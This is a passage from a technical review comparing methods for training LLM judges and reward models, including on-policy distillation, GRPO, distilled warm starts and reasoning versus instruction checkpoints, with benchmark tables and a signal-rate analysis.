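where $q_t$ is the probability that the teacher gives to the student's token and $p_t$ is the student's own. If the student gave a word a probability of 0.10 and the teacher gives it 0.40, the signal is +1.39 and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.02, the signal is −1.61. Unlike GRPO, this method can encourage one sentence in a trace and discourage the next.

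The teachers were the same size as the student. Su and colleagues made three copies of the student's starting checkpoint and used GRPO to train one on mathematics, one on code and one on safety. Each teacher then scored the student's traces in its own field. For comparison, the team ran ordinary GRPO from the same checkpoint on the combined data of about 74,000 pairs. The scores below are averages over 16 tests in the three fields.

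| Starting model | Untrained | GRPO on combined data | On-policy distillation | Teachers, each in its own field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.3 | 71.5 | 75.4 | 77.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.1 | 72.7 | 76.1 | 75.1 |

On-policy distillation beat GRPO by 3 to 4 points, but the comparison was not entirely even. Distillation required three GRPO runs to make the teachers before the student's training began. The teachers also had written criteria for each field, which the GRPO baseline lacked. On 12 of the tests, the R1-Distill student led GRPO by 3.3 points, and the criteria accounted for 1.7 of those points.

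Most of the remaining benefit of on-policy distillation seems to come from combining fields. When Su and colleagues trained on mathematics alone, distillation scored 84.1 on the mathematics tests and GRPO scored 83.9. When they trained on all three fields, distillation scored 86.0 and GRPO scored 81.8. But the mathematics teacher scored 86.9 after what appears to be the same kind of training as the GRPO run that scored 83.9, so a difference of 3 points may not be due to the method.

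The same tests include the released 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, which was trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a distilled warm start. It averaged 71.2, compared with 71.5 for GRPO without a warm start. The training data differ, and Su and colleagues trained specifically for these three fields, so this is only weak evidence that the warm start was unnecessary.

On-policy distillation can also make a student's reasoning rarer when it leads to a right verdict, if the teacher assigns that reasoning a low probability. *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which concerns language models generally, proposes a check against this. It uses a right answer for training only if the teacher assigns the whole trace a higher probability than the student does, and a wrong answer only if the teacher assigns the trace a lower probability.

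### What each option requires

| Option | Needed from another model | Traces to generate | Use of preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled warm start | Written traces | About 11,000 for RM-R1, including o3's rewrites | Filtering or correcting the traces |
| Own traces | Nothing | 40 per pair for EvalPlanner, 4 per example for FARE | Filtering the traces |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the student's tokens | 8 per pair for RM-OPD, throughout training | Training the teachers, but not the student |
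| Pure RL | Nothing | Several per pair, throughout training | Computing the reward |

A developer who distils needs the right to train on the teacher's output, which depends on the teacher's license or terms of service. Training the judge on its own traces avoids the need for that right, if the starting checkpoint's license allows further training.

On-policy distillation rules out many models as teachers for technical reasons. Su and colleagues' method needs the teacher's probability for every token, and it requires the teacher and student to use the same tokenizer. A closed model that returns only text cannot be the teacher, even if its provider permits distillation.

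Having a judge write its own warm-start traces saves less computation than it might seem to. EvalPlanner generates 40 traces for each of roughly 22,000 pairs, or about 870,000 in total, nearly twice the 448,000 that RM-R1 generated during reinforcement learning. FARE would need 10 million traces to cover its full dataset. The saving is in the training step, which is ordinary fine-tuning on one trace per example.

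### Format, habit and the teacher's own contribution

A distilled warm start can teach a model an output format, a habit of analysing before deciding, and the teacher's way of judging. The model's own filtered traces can teach the first two.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much stating criteria helps a judge. They tested an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-27B with and without principles, without training it further. On RewardBench's Chat Hard category, it scored 59.1 with no principles, 64.0 with its own and 68.0 with GPT-4o's, so more than half of the gain came from stating any criteria at all. On PPE's instruction-following pairs, its own principles made no real difference (56.1 without them, 55.8 with them), and GPT-4o's raised the score to 57.3. These figures probably overstate GPT-4o's contribution, because Liu and colleagues kept only the principles that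 had led GPT-4o to the right answer on the same test questions.

The habit also mattered after training. DeepSeek-GRM's average fell by 2.4 points when it did not write principles, twice the loss from removing the warm start. But the habit may not help if it takes the wrong form. When Saha and colleagues had EvalPlanner plan with a fixed list of criteria, it scored 83.9 on RewardBench, about the same as the untrained model. Letting the model choose the form of its plan raised the score to 86.8.

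So format and habit could plausibly explain much of the gain that developers attribute to distillation, especially when that gain is as small as RM-R1's 0.6 points. They are less likely to explain the distilled TIR-Judges' lead on precise instructions, because the judges without a teacher had also practised the format on their own traces. A teacher may be worth using there because it makes checks that the student rarely makes.

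RM-R1's data would allow a direct test. Chen and colleagues could replace the 8,700 teacher traces with correct traces from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct itself, keep the same pairs where possible, and leave the reinforcement learning unchanged. The result on RMB would be the most informative, because the teacher traces helped most there. If the model's own traces produced the same score, the teacher's way of judging would have added nothing measurable.

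## Does starting from a reasoning model give a better judge?

A developer can start reinforcement learning from a reasoning checkpoint without first training it on judging traces. The resulting judges are much better at mathematics and code but often slightly worse at chat. In the closest published comparison, Chen and colleagues trained judges from both instruction and reasoning checkpoints. At 32 billion parameters, the judge from the instruction checkpoint averaged 81.2 over three benchmarks and the one from the reasoning checkpoint averaged 81.5, but the latter was 11.6 points ahead in one category and 6.4 behind in another. The two groups of judges also differ in their prompts, their training data and, at the smallest size, their base model.

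### Reasoning models before any judge training

A reasoning checkpoint has some of its advantage before it is trained to judge. Whitehouse and colleagues tested Llama instruction models alongside R1-Distill-Llama models of the same size.

| Benchmark | 8B instruction | 8B reasoning | 70B instruction | 70B reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 80.8 |
| PPE, pairs with a correct answer | 54.7 | 58.4 | 65.7 | 71.1 |
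| PPE, human preferences | 56.4 | 59.4 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 73.7 | 85.4 | 86.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 | 40.9 | 52.2 | 54.6 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 | 30.5 | 48.6 | 46.0 |

FollowBenchEval has 205 pairs and tests whether a judge detects when a response breaks one of several constraints, such as a word limit on a summary.

The 70-billion-parameter columns give the cleaner comparison because DeepSeek made that reasoning model by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on R1's traces, whereas the smaller reasoning model did not start from the instruction model. At 70 billion parameters, the traces made the model better at finding errors, adding 11.3 points on RM-Bench and 5.4 on the PPE pairs with a correct answer, but they added only 0.2 points on human preferences.

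J1 used reinforcement learning to train the same 70-billion-parameter instruction model as a judge, which added 13.2 points on RM-Bench and 7.9 on RewardBench. General reasoning training alone therefore achieved most of the RM-Bench gain but only about a fifth of the RewardBench gain.

The drop on JudgeBench is surprising, since careful reasoning should help with its difficult comparisons. But chance could explain it. The drop is about nine of the 350 pairs at 70 billion parameters and six at 8 billion, and the larger model's score has a standard error of 2.7 points. A model also loses points on this benchmark if it reasons well but changes its verdict when the order of the responses changes. Reasoning models in general do not struggle on JudgeBench, as OpenAI's o1-mini scored 64.2 and the full DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.9.

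Scores for untrained models are hard to compare across papers. Whitehouse and colleagues give DeepSeek-R1 90.6 on RewardBench, while *Reward Reasoning Model* lists 84.9, taken from earlier work. Most of the gap is in Safety (86.4 and 73.3) and Chat Hard (83.6 and 73.7), and different prompts are a likely cause. The overall gap of 5.7 points is almost four times the 1.5 points that separate the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models on the same benchmark.

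### One model with thinking on and off

Hybrid models such as Alibaba's Qwen3 can reason at length before answering or skip that step. Comparing the two modes keeps the weights the same, so differences between base models can't affect the result. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared them in three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, using the same prompt in both modes, showing every pair in both orders, and giving the models no judge training.

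| Qwen3 model | Thinking | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| | on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 | 62.0 |
| 1.7B | off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| | on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 | 77.9 |
| 4B | off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| | on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

Thinking raised the average by about 10 points at every size. The Reasoning category, which covers mathematics and code, gained 19 to 21 points, while Safety gained at most 3.5. In Jayarao and colleagues' results, Reasoning gained more than Chat Hard at all three sizes, although they write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap.

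The Chat Hard gain still matters because it reached 18.7 points in the 4-billion-parameter model. In many of those pairs, one response is worse because it missed a detail of the instruction, which a model can catch by working through the text. The smallest model stayed below 50% on Chat Hard even with thinking on, so it may be unable to use the extra reasoning.

Jayarao and colleagues also tried other ways to improve the non-thinking models. Giving the 4-billion-parameter model a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised its average by 6.2 points, compared with 10.5 from thinking. Knowing a good answer may account for much of the gain from reasoning. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised the average by 4.5 points and took about eight times the baseline's computation, while thinking took less than twice the baseline's.

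On Safety, the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher with a rubric (95.3) than with thinking (87.7). Jayarao and colleagues had prepared a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, so the model received guidance fitted to the test. Even so, the result suggests that safety comparisons depend heavily on knowing the policy that the labels follow, which a model can't work out by reasoning alone.

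This experiment measures the value of writing out reasoning, which is only part of what a reasoning checkpoint offers. Both modes of Qwen3 share whatever the model learned from training on mathematics and code, so the non-thinking mode is a different baseline from an instruction checkpoint without that training.

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) extends the comparison to code, testing how well judges compare answers to tasks in writing code, repairing it and generating tests. Thinking models did best, and Qwen3-8B had higher overall accuracy than Self-Taught 70B, a much larger model trained specifically to judge. Several non-thinking models, including Claude 3.5, scored below 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Further tuning thinking models for judging did not always improve them, which suggests that understanding code mattered more for this task than practice at comparing answers.

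*LegalRewardBench* (2026) finds that thinking usually improves judgements of Chinese legal answers too. The language of the reasoning made no consistent difference, even though the questions were in Chinese. A judge can check legal answers for unsupported claims and faulty steps, so reasoning seems to help wherever a judge can check an answer, not only in mathematics.

### Reinforcement learning from R1-Distill-Qwen

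*Reward Reasoning Model* (May 2025) applies pure RL to R1-Distill-Qwen checkpoints, which gives the judges RRM-7B and RRM-32B. The developers collected about 420,000 preference pairs from four sources:

- 80,000 from the Skywork preference data
- 80,000 from Tülu 3, an open collection of training data
- 80,000 built from Tülu 3 prompts, with two responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model and a label from GPT-4o
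- 180,000 built from questions with known answers, pairing a correct response with an incorrect one

The developers changed the proportions of these sources for both judges, drawing five Skywork pairs for every one from each of the other sources. They left the 180,000 pairs with known answers out of RRM-7B's mixture. GRPO compared 16 traces of up to 8,192 tokens for each pair.

The prompt tells the judge to output only its verdict, which would leave an instruction model little room for analysis. A reasoning checkpoint does its analysis first, in a separate thinking phase. After that phase, RRM-32B always stated its decision in 100 tokens or fewer.

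To test whether the reasoning helps, the developers used the same checkpoints and data to train a second pair of models, called DirectJudge, that give a verdict without reasoning. The last column shows agreement with human labels on PandaLM.

| Judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RewardBench average | PandaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 70.3 |
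| RRM-7B | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 | 82.2 | 72.9 |
| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1 | 85.1 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 90.4 | 76.7 |
| RRM-32B | 94.7 | 81.1 | 90.7 | 98.3 | 91.2 | 78.8 |

The whole gain on RewardBench comes from the Reasoning category, where scores rose by 10.5 points at 7B and 7.4 at 32B. On the other three categories, the reasoning judges scored an average of 0.8 points lower at 7B and 1.4 lower at 32B. RRM-32B lost 4.0 points in Chat Hard, the category where thinking helped the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 a lot. A large model trained directly on the labels can apparently learn to notice subtle errors without the written reasoning that an untrained model may need.

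Reasoning looks more helpful on PandaLM's general requests, where agreement rose by 2.6 points at 7B and 2.1 at 32B. With about 1,000 comparisons, each score has a standard error of around 1.4 points, so neither gain is conclusive on its own. RM-R1's ablation showed that written reasoning can matter far more on RMB than on RewardBench. RRM does not report RMB scores, so its judges' reasoning could help more on everyday requests than RewardBench indicates.

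Reinforcement learning changed the way the checkpoint reasoned about pairs. The developers counted traces that contained keywords such as "wait" for reflection and "alternatively" for a change of approach. Reflection words appeared in 52.8% of traces from the original R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 63.3% of those from RRM-32B. Words for a change of approach rose from 33.7% to 40.6%, while phrases for breaking a problem down fell from 16.9% to 8.4%. The developers interpret this as a shift from solving the problem towards comparing the two answers. Keywords are a crude measure, though, and the list of comparison keywords includes "more", which can appear in almost any text.

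The judges' strength in mathematics carries over to choosing among many answers. RRM-7B ran a knockout tournament over 32 responses to each question. It picked a correct response to 82.0% of the competition mathematics questions, compared with 56.9% for GPT-4o, which used a different prompt. RRM-7B's lead was smaller on MMLU-Pro's exam questions (69.1% to 64.8%) and on graduate-level science (49.2% to 46.3%).

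A judge's low score on chat benchmarks may matter less in practice than it seems to. RRM-7B scores 87.7 in RewardBench's Chat category, while GPT-4o scores 96.1. The developers had three judges, including these two, label pairs for training Qwen2.5-7B, then tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard, a set of demanding user requests. The model trained on RRM-7B's labels scored 53.8 and the one trained on GPT-4o's scored 51.9, a difference within the margin of error.

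None of these experiments isolates the effect of the starting point. DirectJudge and RRM both began from reasoning checkpoints, so comparing them shows what reasoning adds to such a model. Testing the starting point would require a third judge, trained on the same data from an instruction-tuned checkpoint.

### The two RM-R1 families

Chen and colleagues trained two families of judges, one from instruction models and one from reasoning models. They gave the Qwen2.5 instruction models a distilled warm start before reinforcement learning. They applied reinforcement learning directly to the R1-Distill-Qwen reasoning models, because DeepSeek had already trained those on long reasoning.

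| Size | Start | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Instruction | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 |
| | Reasoning | 80.1 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 69.2 |
| 14B | Instruction | 88.2 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 77.8 |
| | Reasoning | 88.9 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| 32B | Instruction | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| | Reasoning | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |

At every size, the reasoning judge scores higher than the instruction judge on RM-Bench and lower on RMB. The results by category show why. For each category, the table below gives the reasoning judge's score minus the instruction judge's.

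| Category | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | +16.9 | +15.1 | +11.6 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | +1.6 | +8.9 | +7.3 |
| Reasoning (RewardBench) | +0.3 | +3.5 | +1.6 |
| Chat (RewardBench) | −5.2 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| Chat Hard (RewardBench) | −8.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Chat (RM-Bench) | −2.6 | −3.8 | −1.1 |
| Helpfulness, pairs (RMB) | −8.2 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Helpfulness, best of several (RMB) | −9.2 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
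| Safety (RewardBench) | −6.8 | +2.4 | −0.8 |
| Safety (RM-Bench) | −7.3 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Harmlessness, pairs (RMB) | −10.1 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| Harmlessness, best of several (RMB) | −17.9 | −0.7 | −6.4 |

The reasoning judges' lead in mathematics is far too large to be due to chance. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 91.8 and the instruction judge scored 80.2. Even the 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, at 83.9, beat the 32-billion-parameter instruction judge.

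At the two larger sizes, most of the reasoning start's losses in chat and helpfulness are small. RM-Bench has only 129 chat prompts, which gives each score a standard error of nearly 4 points, so none of its three chat differences is strong evidence alone. But across the five chat and helpfulness rows and three sizes, the reasoning start is behind in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. This is weaker evidence than 15 independent tests because the same few models produced all of the scores, but it makes an undetected advantage in chat unlikely.

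Safety results conflict. At 32 billion parameters, harmlessness accounts for about four fifths of the reasoning judge's deficit on RMB, yet the same judge is slightly ahead on RM-Bench's safety category. The two benchmarks may differ in which refusals are labeled proper and which unhelpful.

In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the worse response has the more elaborate style. Starting from a reasoning model added 8.4 points on these at 7B, and 5.6 and 6.3 points at the two larger sizes. On the easy comparisons, where style favours the better response, it lost 3.3 points at 7B and gained a little over 3 at the larger sizes. A judge that checks the content seems to depend less on style.

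Whether starting from a reasoning model gives a higher overall score depends on how much mathematics and code the benchmarks contain. The average weights the three benchmarks equally, and each has four equal parts. Three of those twelve parts are mathematics or code, so they make up a quarter of the average.

| Size | Mathematics and code (3 parts) | Everything else (9 parts) | Published average |
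|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | +6.3 | −8.4 | −4.7 |
| 14B | +9.2 | −0.8 | +1.8 |
| 32B | +6.8 | −1.8 | +0.3 |

If $w$ is the share of mathematics and code in the judge's work, the 32-billion-parameter judge that starts from a reasoning model scores higher when $6.8w > 1.8(1-w)$, or when $w$ exceeds about 21%. The published average sets $w$ at 25%, just above that threshold, so the two judges nearly tie. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 8% at 14 billion parameters and 57% at 7 billion. A developer who wants a reward for a coding model would therefore choose differently from one who trains a general chat assistant.

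### What else differs between the families

The starting checkpoint is only one of several differences in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

| | Instruction family | Reasoning family |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher traces | about 8,700 on judging, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | about 800,000 on general subjects, from DeepSeek-R1 |
| Pairs for reinforcement learning | about 64,000 | about 72,000 |
| Prompt | sort the task, then write a solution or a weighted rubric | judge the responses and end with a verdict |
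| Learning rate at 14B | 0.0000007 | 0.000001 |
| Learning rate at 32B | 0.0000005 | 0.0000008 |

The prompt is the most important of these for chat. Instruction judges get detailed directions for writing a rubric, while reasoning judges get a short request for an impartial evaluation. In Chen and colleagues' pure RL runs, switching an instruction model from a short prompt to the full one added 1.3 points on RewardBench. A similar gain would make up much of the reasoning judges' deficit outside mathematics and code at 14 and 32 billion parameters. The lack of a rubric could also explain the loss on harmlessness, because Jayarao and colleagues found that rubrics helped most with safety. Chen and colleagues report no run that gives a reasoning checkpoint the full prompt.

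The prompt is a less likely explanation for the lead in mathematics. The instruction judge was already prompted to solve the problem before comparing the responses, but it still scored 11.6 points lower at 32 billion parameters, probably because it reached more wrong solutions.

The teacher traces differ in kind as well as number. Only the instruction judge was trained on demonstrations of judging, including on chat and safety. A warm start on such demonstrations might therefore fix the reasoning judge's weakness in chat. Testing this would take one more run, training the R1-Distill checkpoint to imitate the 8,700 judging traces before reinforcement learning.

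Chen and colleagues call their instruction judges data-efficient because they needed far fewer distilled examples, but the number of examples is a poor measure of cost. DeepSeek had already produced the larger set and released the models trained on it, so a developer who starts from one of those models needs no teacher traces of their own. The count also leaves out the examples Alibaba used to turn its base models into instruction models.

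The extra pairs for the reasoning family matter less because the instruction family saw the same pairs, and so had access to the same labels, during fine-tuning. The higher learning rates could have an effect in either direction, which Chen and colleagues do not test.

### The mathematics model behind the smallest judges

The 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge does so much worse than the larger ones that its result needs a separate explanation. Its starting checkpoint, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was built on a mathematics model, while the two larger checkpoints were built on general models. So the comparison at this size is between a general instruction model and a mathematics model trained to reason.

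RRM-7B and DirectJudge-7B help to test this explanation because they began from the same checkpoint but had different prompts and data.

| 7B judge | Starting checkpoint | Writes reasoning | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | yes | 94.1 | 74.6 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| RM-R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | 88.9 | 66.2 | 78.4 | 87.0 |
| RRM-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | yes | 87.7 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 90.0 |
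| DirectJudge-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | no | 86.0 | 69.7 | 85.5 | 79.5 |

All three judges trained from the R1-Distill checkpoint score between 86 and 89 in Chat, at least 5 points below the judge trained from the instruction checkpoint. DirectJudge-7B writes no reasoning, so overthinking easy requests can't explain its low score. The weakness seems to come from the checkpoint. A mathematics model was probably trained on less of the everyday material that chat comparisons involve, and reinforcement learning with a few tens of thousands of pairs did not make up for that.

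In Safety, however, DirectJudge-7B matched the instruction judge, and only the two judges that reason fell behind. The checkpoint could evidently learn the safety labels, but its reasoning sometimes led it to verdicts that contradicted them. At 32 billion parameters, RRM scored slightly higher in Safety than DirectJudge, so the problem may be limited to small models.

The gains in mathematics and code are also consistent with a specialised base model. On RM-Bench, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge gained 16.9 points in mathematics but only 1.6 in code. With general base models, the gains in code were 8.9 and 7.3 points.

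RRM-7B shows the same advantage over the 8-billion-parameter J1, which started from a Llama instruction model. RRM-7B scored 88.0 on PPE's mathematics pairs and J1 scored 70.0, but on exam questions they scored 66.5 and 65.6. J1's training even included mathematics pairs from the same source as the test, while RRM-7B's mixture left out the 180,000 pairs with known answers. RRM-7B did train on some mathematics in the Skywork data, but most of its lead probably came from the starting model.

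The 14- and 32-billion-parameter results are therefore the better guide to what general reasoning training adds. In those results, models with this training score 7 to 9 points higher in mathematics and code and 1 or 2 points lower elsewhere, though the prompt may have caused the drop.

### The same reinforcement learning from both checkpoints

Su and colleagues trained GRPO baselines from both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the same data, which gives a more closely matched comparison at 7 billion parameters. The instruction model was ahead before training but slightly behind afterward.

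The reasoning checkpoint gained 9.6 points from reinforcement learning and the instruction checkpoint gained 5.2. A checkpoint's score before this training is therefore a poor guide to how well it can judge afterwards. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B may have been able to check an answer but not to turn the check into a verdict, a skill it can gain quickly through reinforcement learning. But the tests cover only mathematics, code and safety, and leave out the chat comparisons where this checkpoint was weakest in the RM-R1 family.

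Newer models such as Qwen3 combine instruction following and long reasoning in one checkpoint, so developers have less need to choose between the two. The J1 judge built on Qwen3-32B roughly matched the one built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on RewardBench but led it by 7.6 points on RM-Bench. The lead was again larger on the benchmark that demands more reasoning, although the two base models come from different companies and differ in size.

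A fairer test of the prompt would use a hybrid model such as Qwen3-8B. A developer could train it four times on the same pairs, with thinking on or off and with a rubric prompt or a short one. If the rubric prompt removed the thinking judge's losses in chat, the prompt would probably be the cause of those losses in RM-R1. This test could not measure the effect of the earlier reasoning training, because both modes share the same weights.

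R1-Distill-Llama-70B and the larger Llama version of J1 both began from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so they could be used to test whether starting from a reasoning model gives a better judge. Whitehouse and colleagues tested the distilled model only as DeepSeek had released it, without further training. Running J1's reinforcement learning on the distilled model, with the same prompt and 22,000 pairs, would produce a judge that differs from J1 only in having first been trained on the 800,000 reasoning traces.

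## Why would a warm start help or hurt?

Developers of mathematics models often fine-tune before reinforcement learning because a weak model may solve hard problems too rarely to learn from its successes. Judges seldom have that problem, since even a guess between two answers is right half the time, so a warm start has to help them in other ways. Chen and colleagues suggest that it supplies good rubrics that a weak model would not find alone, and that it steadies training. They also warn that a distilled model can overfit to patterns in its teacher's traces.

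### How often a pair gives a signal

GRPO learns from a pair only if some of the sampled verdicts are right and others are wrong. Suppose each of $G$ traces independently reaches the right verdict with probability $p$. The chance that all are right or all are wrong, so that the pair gives no signal, is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

When each group has seven traces, as in RM-R1, a guessing judge gets no signal from $2 \times 0.5^7$ of its groups, or 1.6%. A judge with 90% accuracy gets no signal from $0.9^7$ of its groups, or 48%. A mathematics model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries gets no signal from $0.999^7$ of its groups, or 99.3%.

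| Chance that one trace is right | No signal with 7 traces | No signal with 16 traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.3% | 98.4% |
| 50% | 1.6% | under 0.01% |
| 75% | 13% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 48% | 19% |
| 95% | 70% | 44% |

A good warm start therefore makes easy pairs less useful. If it raised accuracy on the training pairs from 75% to 90%, the number of informative groups in one pass over 64,000 pairs would fall from about 55,000 to 33,000. The developer can compensate by sampling more traces, as *Reward Reasoning Model* does by sampling 16, or by choosing harder pairs, as Hu and colleagues did. STEP-GRM's developers select pairs of medium difficulty to train their judge.

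Real datasets lose more signal than the table suggests, because their pairs vary in difficulty. If a judge averages 75% on a set of equally hard pairs, 13% of groups give no signal. If it has the same average because it guesses on half the pairs and always gets the other half right, 51% of groups give no signal.

A high rate of signal also doesn't mean the signal is useful. When the judge only guesses on a pair, 98% of groups give a signal, but all of it comes from luck. Accuracy is near 50% both on that pair and on one where half the traces contain a sound argument and the rest a consistent mistake, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

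The arithmetic assumes that the judge produces a readable verdict. If it did so in only 1% of traces and half of those verdicts were right, 3.4% of groups would contain a success. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports that GRPO without a warm start brought limited benefit in a task close to judging, deciding whether a meme is hateful, because the model had to learn the output format and the decision boundary together. However, many instruction-tuned checkpoints can already produce the required format, including the Qwen3-8B checkpoint that TIR-Judge started from.

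### Escaping a low success rate

Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, give a theoretical reason for fine-tuning before reinforcement learning when success is rare. They follow the probability $p$ that a model gives the correct answer to one example. In an idealised version of training with continuous updates, it grows as

$$\dot p = p^2 \lVert s \rVert^2 \ \text{(reinforcement learning)}, \qquad \dot p = p \lVert s \rVert^2 \ \text{(likelihood training)},$$

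where $s$ measures how strongly the model's parameters affect the log-probability of that answer. The extra factor of $p$ arises because a model trained by reinforcement learning has to produce the answer before it can learn from it. From a small starting probability $p_0$, the time to escape grows like $1/p_0$ under reinforcement learning but only like $\log(1/p_0)$ under likelihood training.

If $\lVert s \rVert$ stays constant, the time to reach 50% is proportional to $1/p_0 - 2$ with reinforcement learning and $\log(1/2p_0)$ with likelihood training. A model that starts at one success in 1,000 needs 998 units of time with reinforcement learning and 6.2 with likelihood training. One that starts at 25%, like a guessing judge that must be right in both orders, needs 2 units and 0.7. A guessing judge that sees only one order starts at 50%, the highest target the theorem allows, so it needs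 no time with either method.

On other tasks, reinforcement learning has stalled when it started after too little fine-tuning. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) tested this on tasks where models had to choose sequences of actions, starting reinforcement learning from checkpoints saved at different points in fine-tuning. When it started after 21% of the fine-tuning steps, all three types of model earned zero reward throughout. When it started after 43%, two of the three began to learn. A judge choosing between two answers should not get stuck at zero reward like this unless it fails to produce verdicts.

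But a model that earns rewards regularly can still improve slowly. In a pilot for *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct began with a mean reward of 0.311 on a set of hard tasks. After 15 steps of GRPO it scored 0.314, while one pass of fine-tuning on correct answers took it to 0.785. The researchers acknowledge that 15 steps is short. The model may also have always solved or never solved many of the tasks, despite averaging 0.311, which would leave GRPO little to learn from.

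Likelihood training fits wrong labels as readily as right ones, which is a drawback for preference data. When Lin and Ie corrupted 20% of the labels in a financial question-answering dataset, pure likelihood training lost 6 to 7 points, while a setting between the two methods lost less than one. By analogy, a warm start on traces that justify mistaken preference labels could teach a judge those mistakes, though the experiment did not involve judges.

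### What a correctness reward cannot see

Reinforcement learning also rewards verdicts that are right by luck, which is a different problem from missing rewards. In the earlier example, the judge is right 60% of the time, with a sound analysis in 20% of its traces and a coin flip in the other 80%. In a large group, GRPO gives each right verdict an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. The sound traces always get +0.82, while the guesses average −0.20. Training therefore still favours sound analysis over guessing, but it takes many samples for the penalties for wrong guesses to reliably outweigh the rewards for lucky ones.

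More samples don't help when an unsound method reaches the right verdict as often as a sound one. A judge that prefers better-organised answers may agree with the labels as often as one that checks the facts, and the correctness reward then treats the two alike. *Judging the Justification* (2026) makes this point about training on verdicts alone, and its own method also favours the better-argued of two correct judgements.

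*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares two versions of a judge that differ only in their reward. The first is rewarded for its verdict alone, while the second has that reward multiplied by a score for its written reasons. The second version did better, by a large margin on code. The researchers take this as a sign that rewarding verdicts alone does not teach a judge a reliable idea of correct code. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

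A warm start can increase the share of sound reasoning traces when reinforcement learning begins, so more of the early reward goes to good analysis, but it does not change what the reward measures. If careful fact-checking learned from the teacher improves the prose but not the verdict, a correctness reward does nothing to preserve that fact-checking, and RM-R1's small penalty for drifting from the distilled model does little to preserve it.

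### Finding a good rubric by sampling

Chen and colleagues' one direct piece of evidence that pure RL misses good rubrics is a comparison between 14-billion-parameter judges on the earlier question about sickle-cell symptoms. The pure RL judge weighted relevance at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30% and clarity at 30%. It left out accuracy and chose the longer list, which included doubtful symptoms. A single example can't show how often this failure happens or whether the warm start prevents it.

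By a rough calculation, sampling should be enough if the judge's traces already include a useful criterion often enough. Suppose traces that include an accuracy criterion reach the right verdict 80% of the time, and other traces 70%. With about 64 traces that include the criterion, that difference would be twice its standard error. If one in 100 of RM-R1's traces included the criterion at the start, the judge would write 64 of them within the first 1,000 pairs. If only one in 10,000 did, the whole run of about 448,000 traces would contain about 45, and the benefit would be hard to distinguish from chance.

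Exploration therefore fails for criteria that are very rare or barely affect the verdict. Accuracy is too ordinary a criterion to be very rare in a 14-billion-parameter model's rubrics. Prompting the judge to consider accuracy might make it common without a teacher, but Chen and colleagues did not try this.

Mathematics and puzzle tasks provide better evidence that a model's initial behaviour affects how much it gains from reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen-2.5-3B with Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Qwen often checked its work and backtracked before any reinforcement learning, and improved greatly with training. Llama rarely did either and soon stopped improving. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that already appear in successful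 attempts. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) describes the follow-up, in which Llama first learned from synthetic traces containing these behaviours and then matched Qwen's progress.

*OctoThinker* (2025) finds a similar split in mathematics between base models from the same two families. Qwen2.5-3B improved across benchmarks, and its correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama-3.2-3B typically wrote an answer box first and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. It gained little, and on one set of school problems it got worse.

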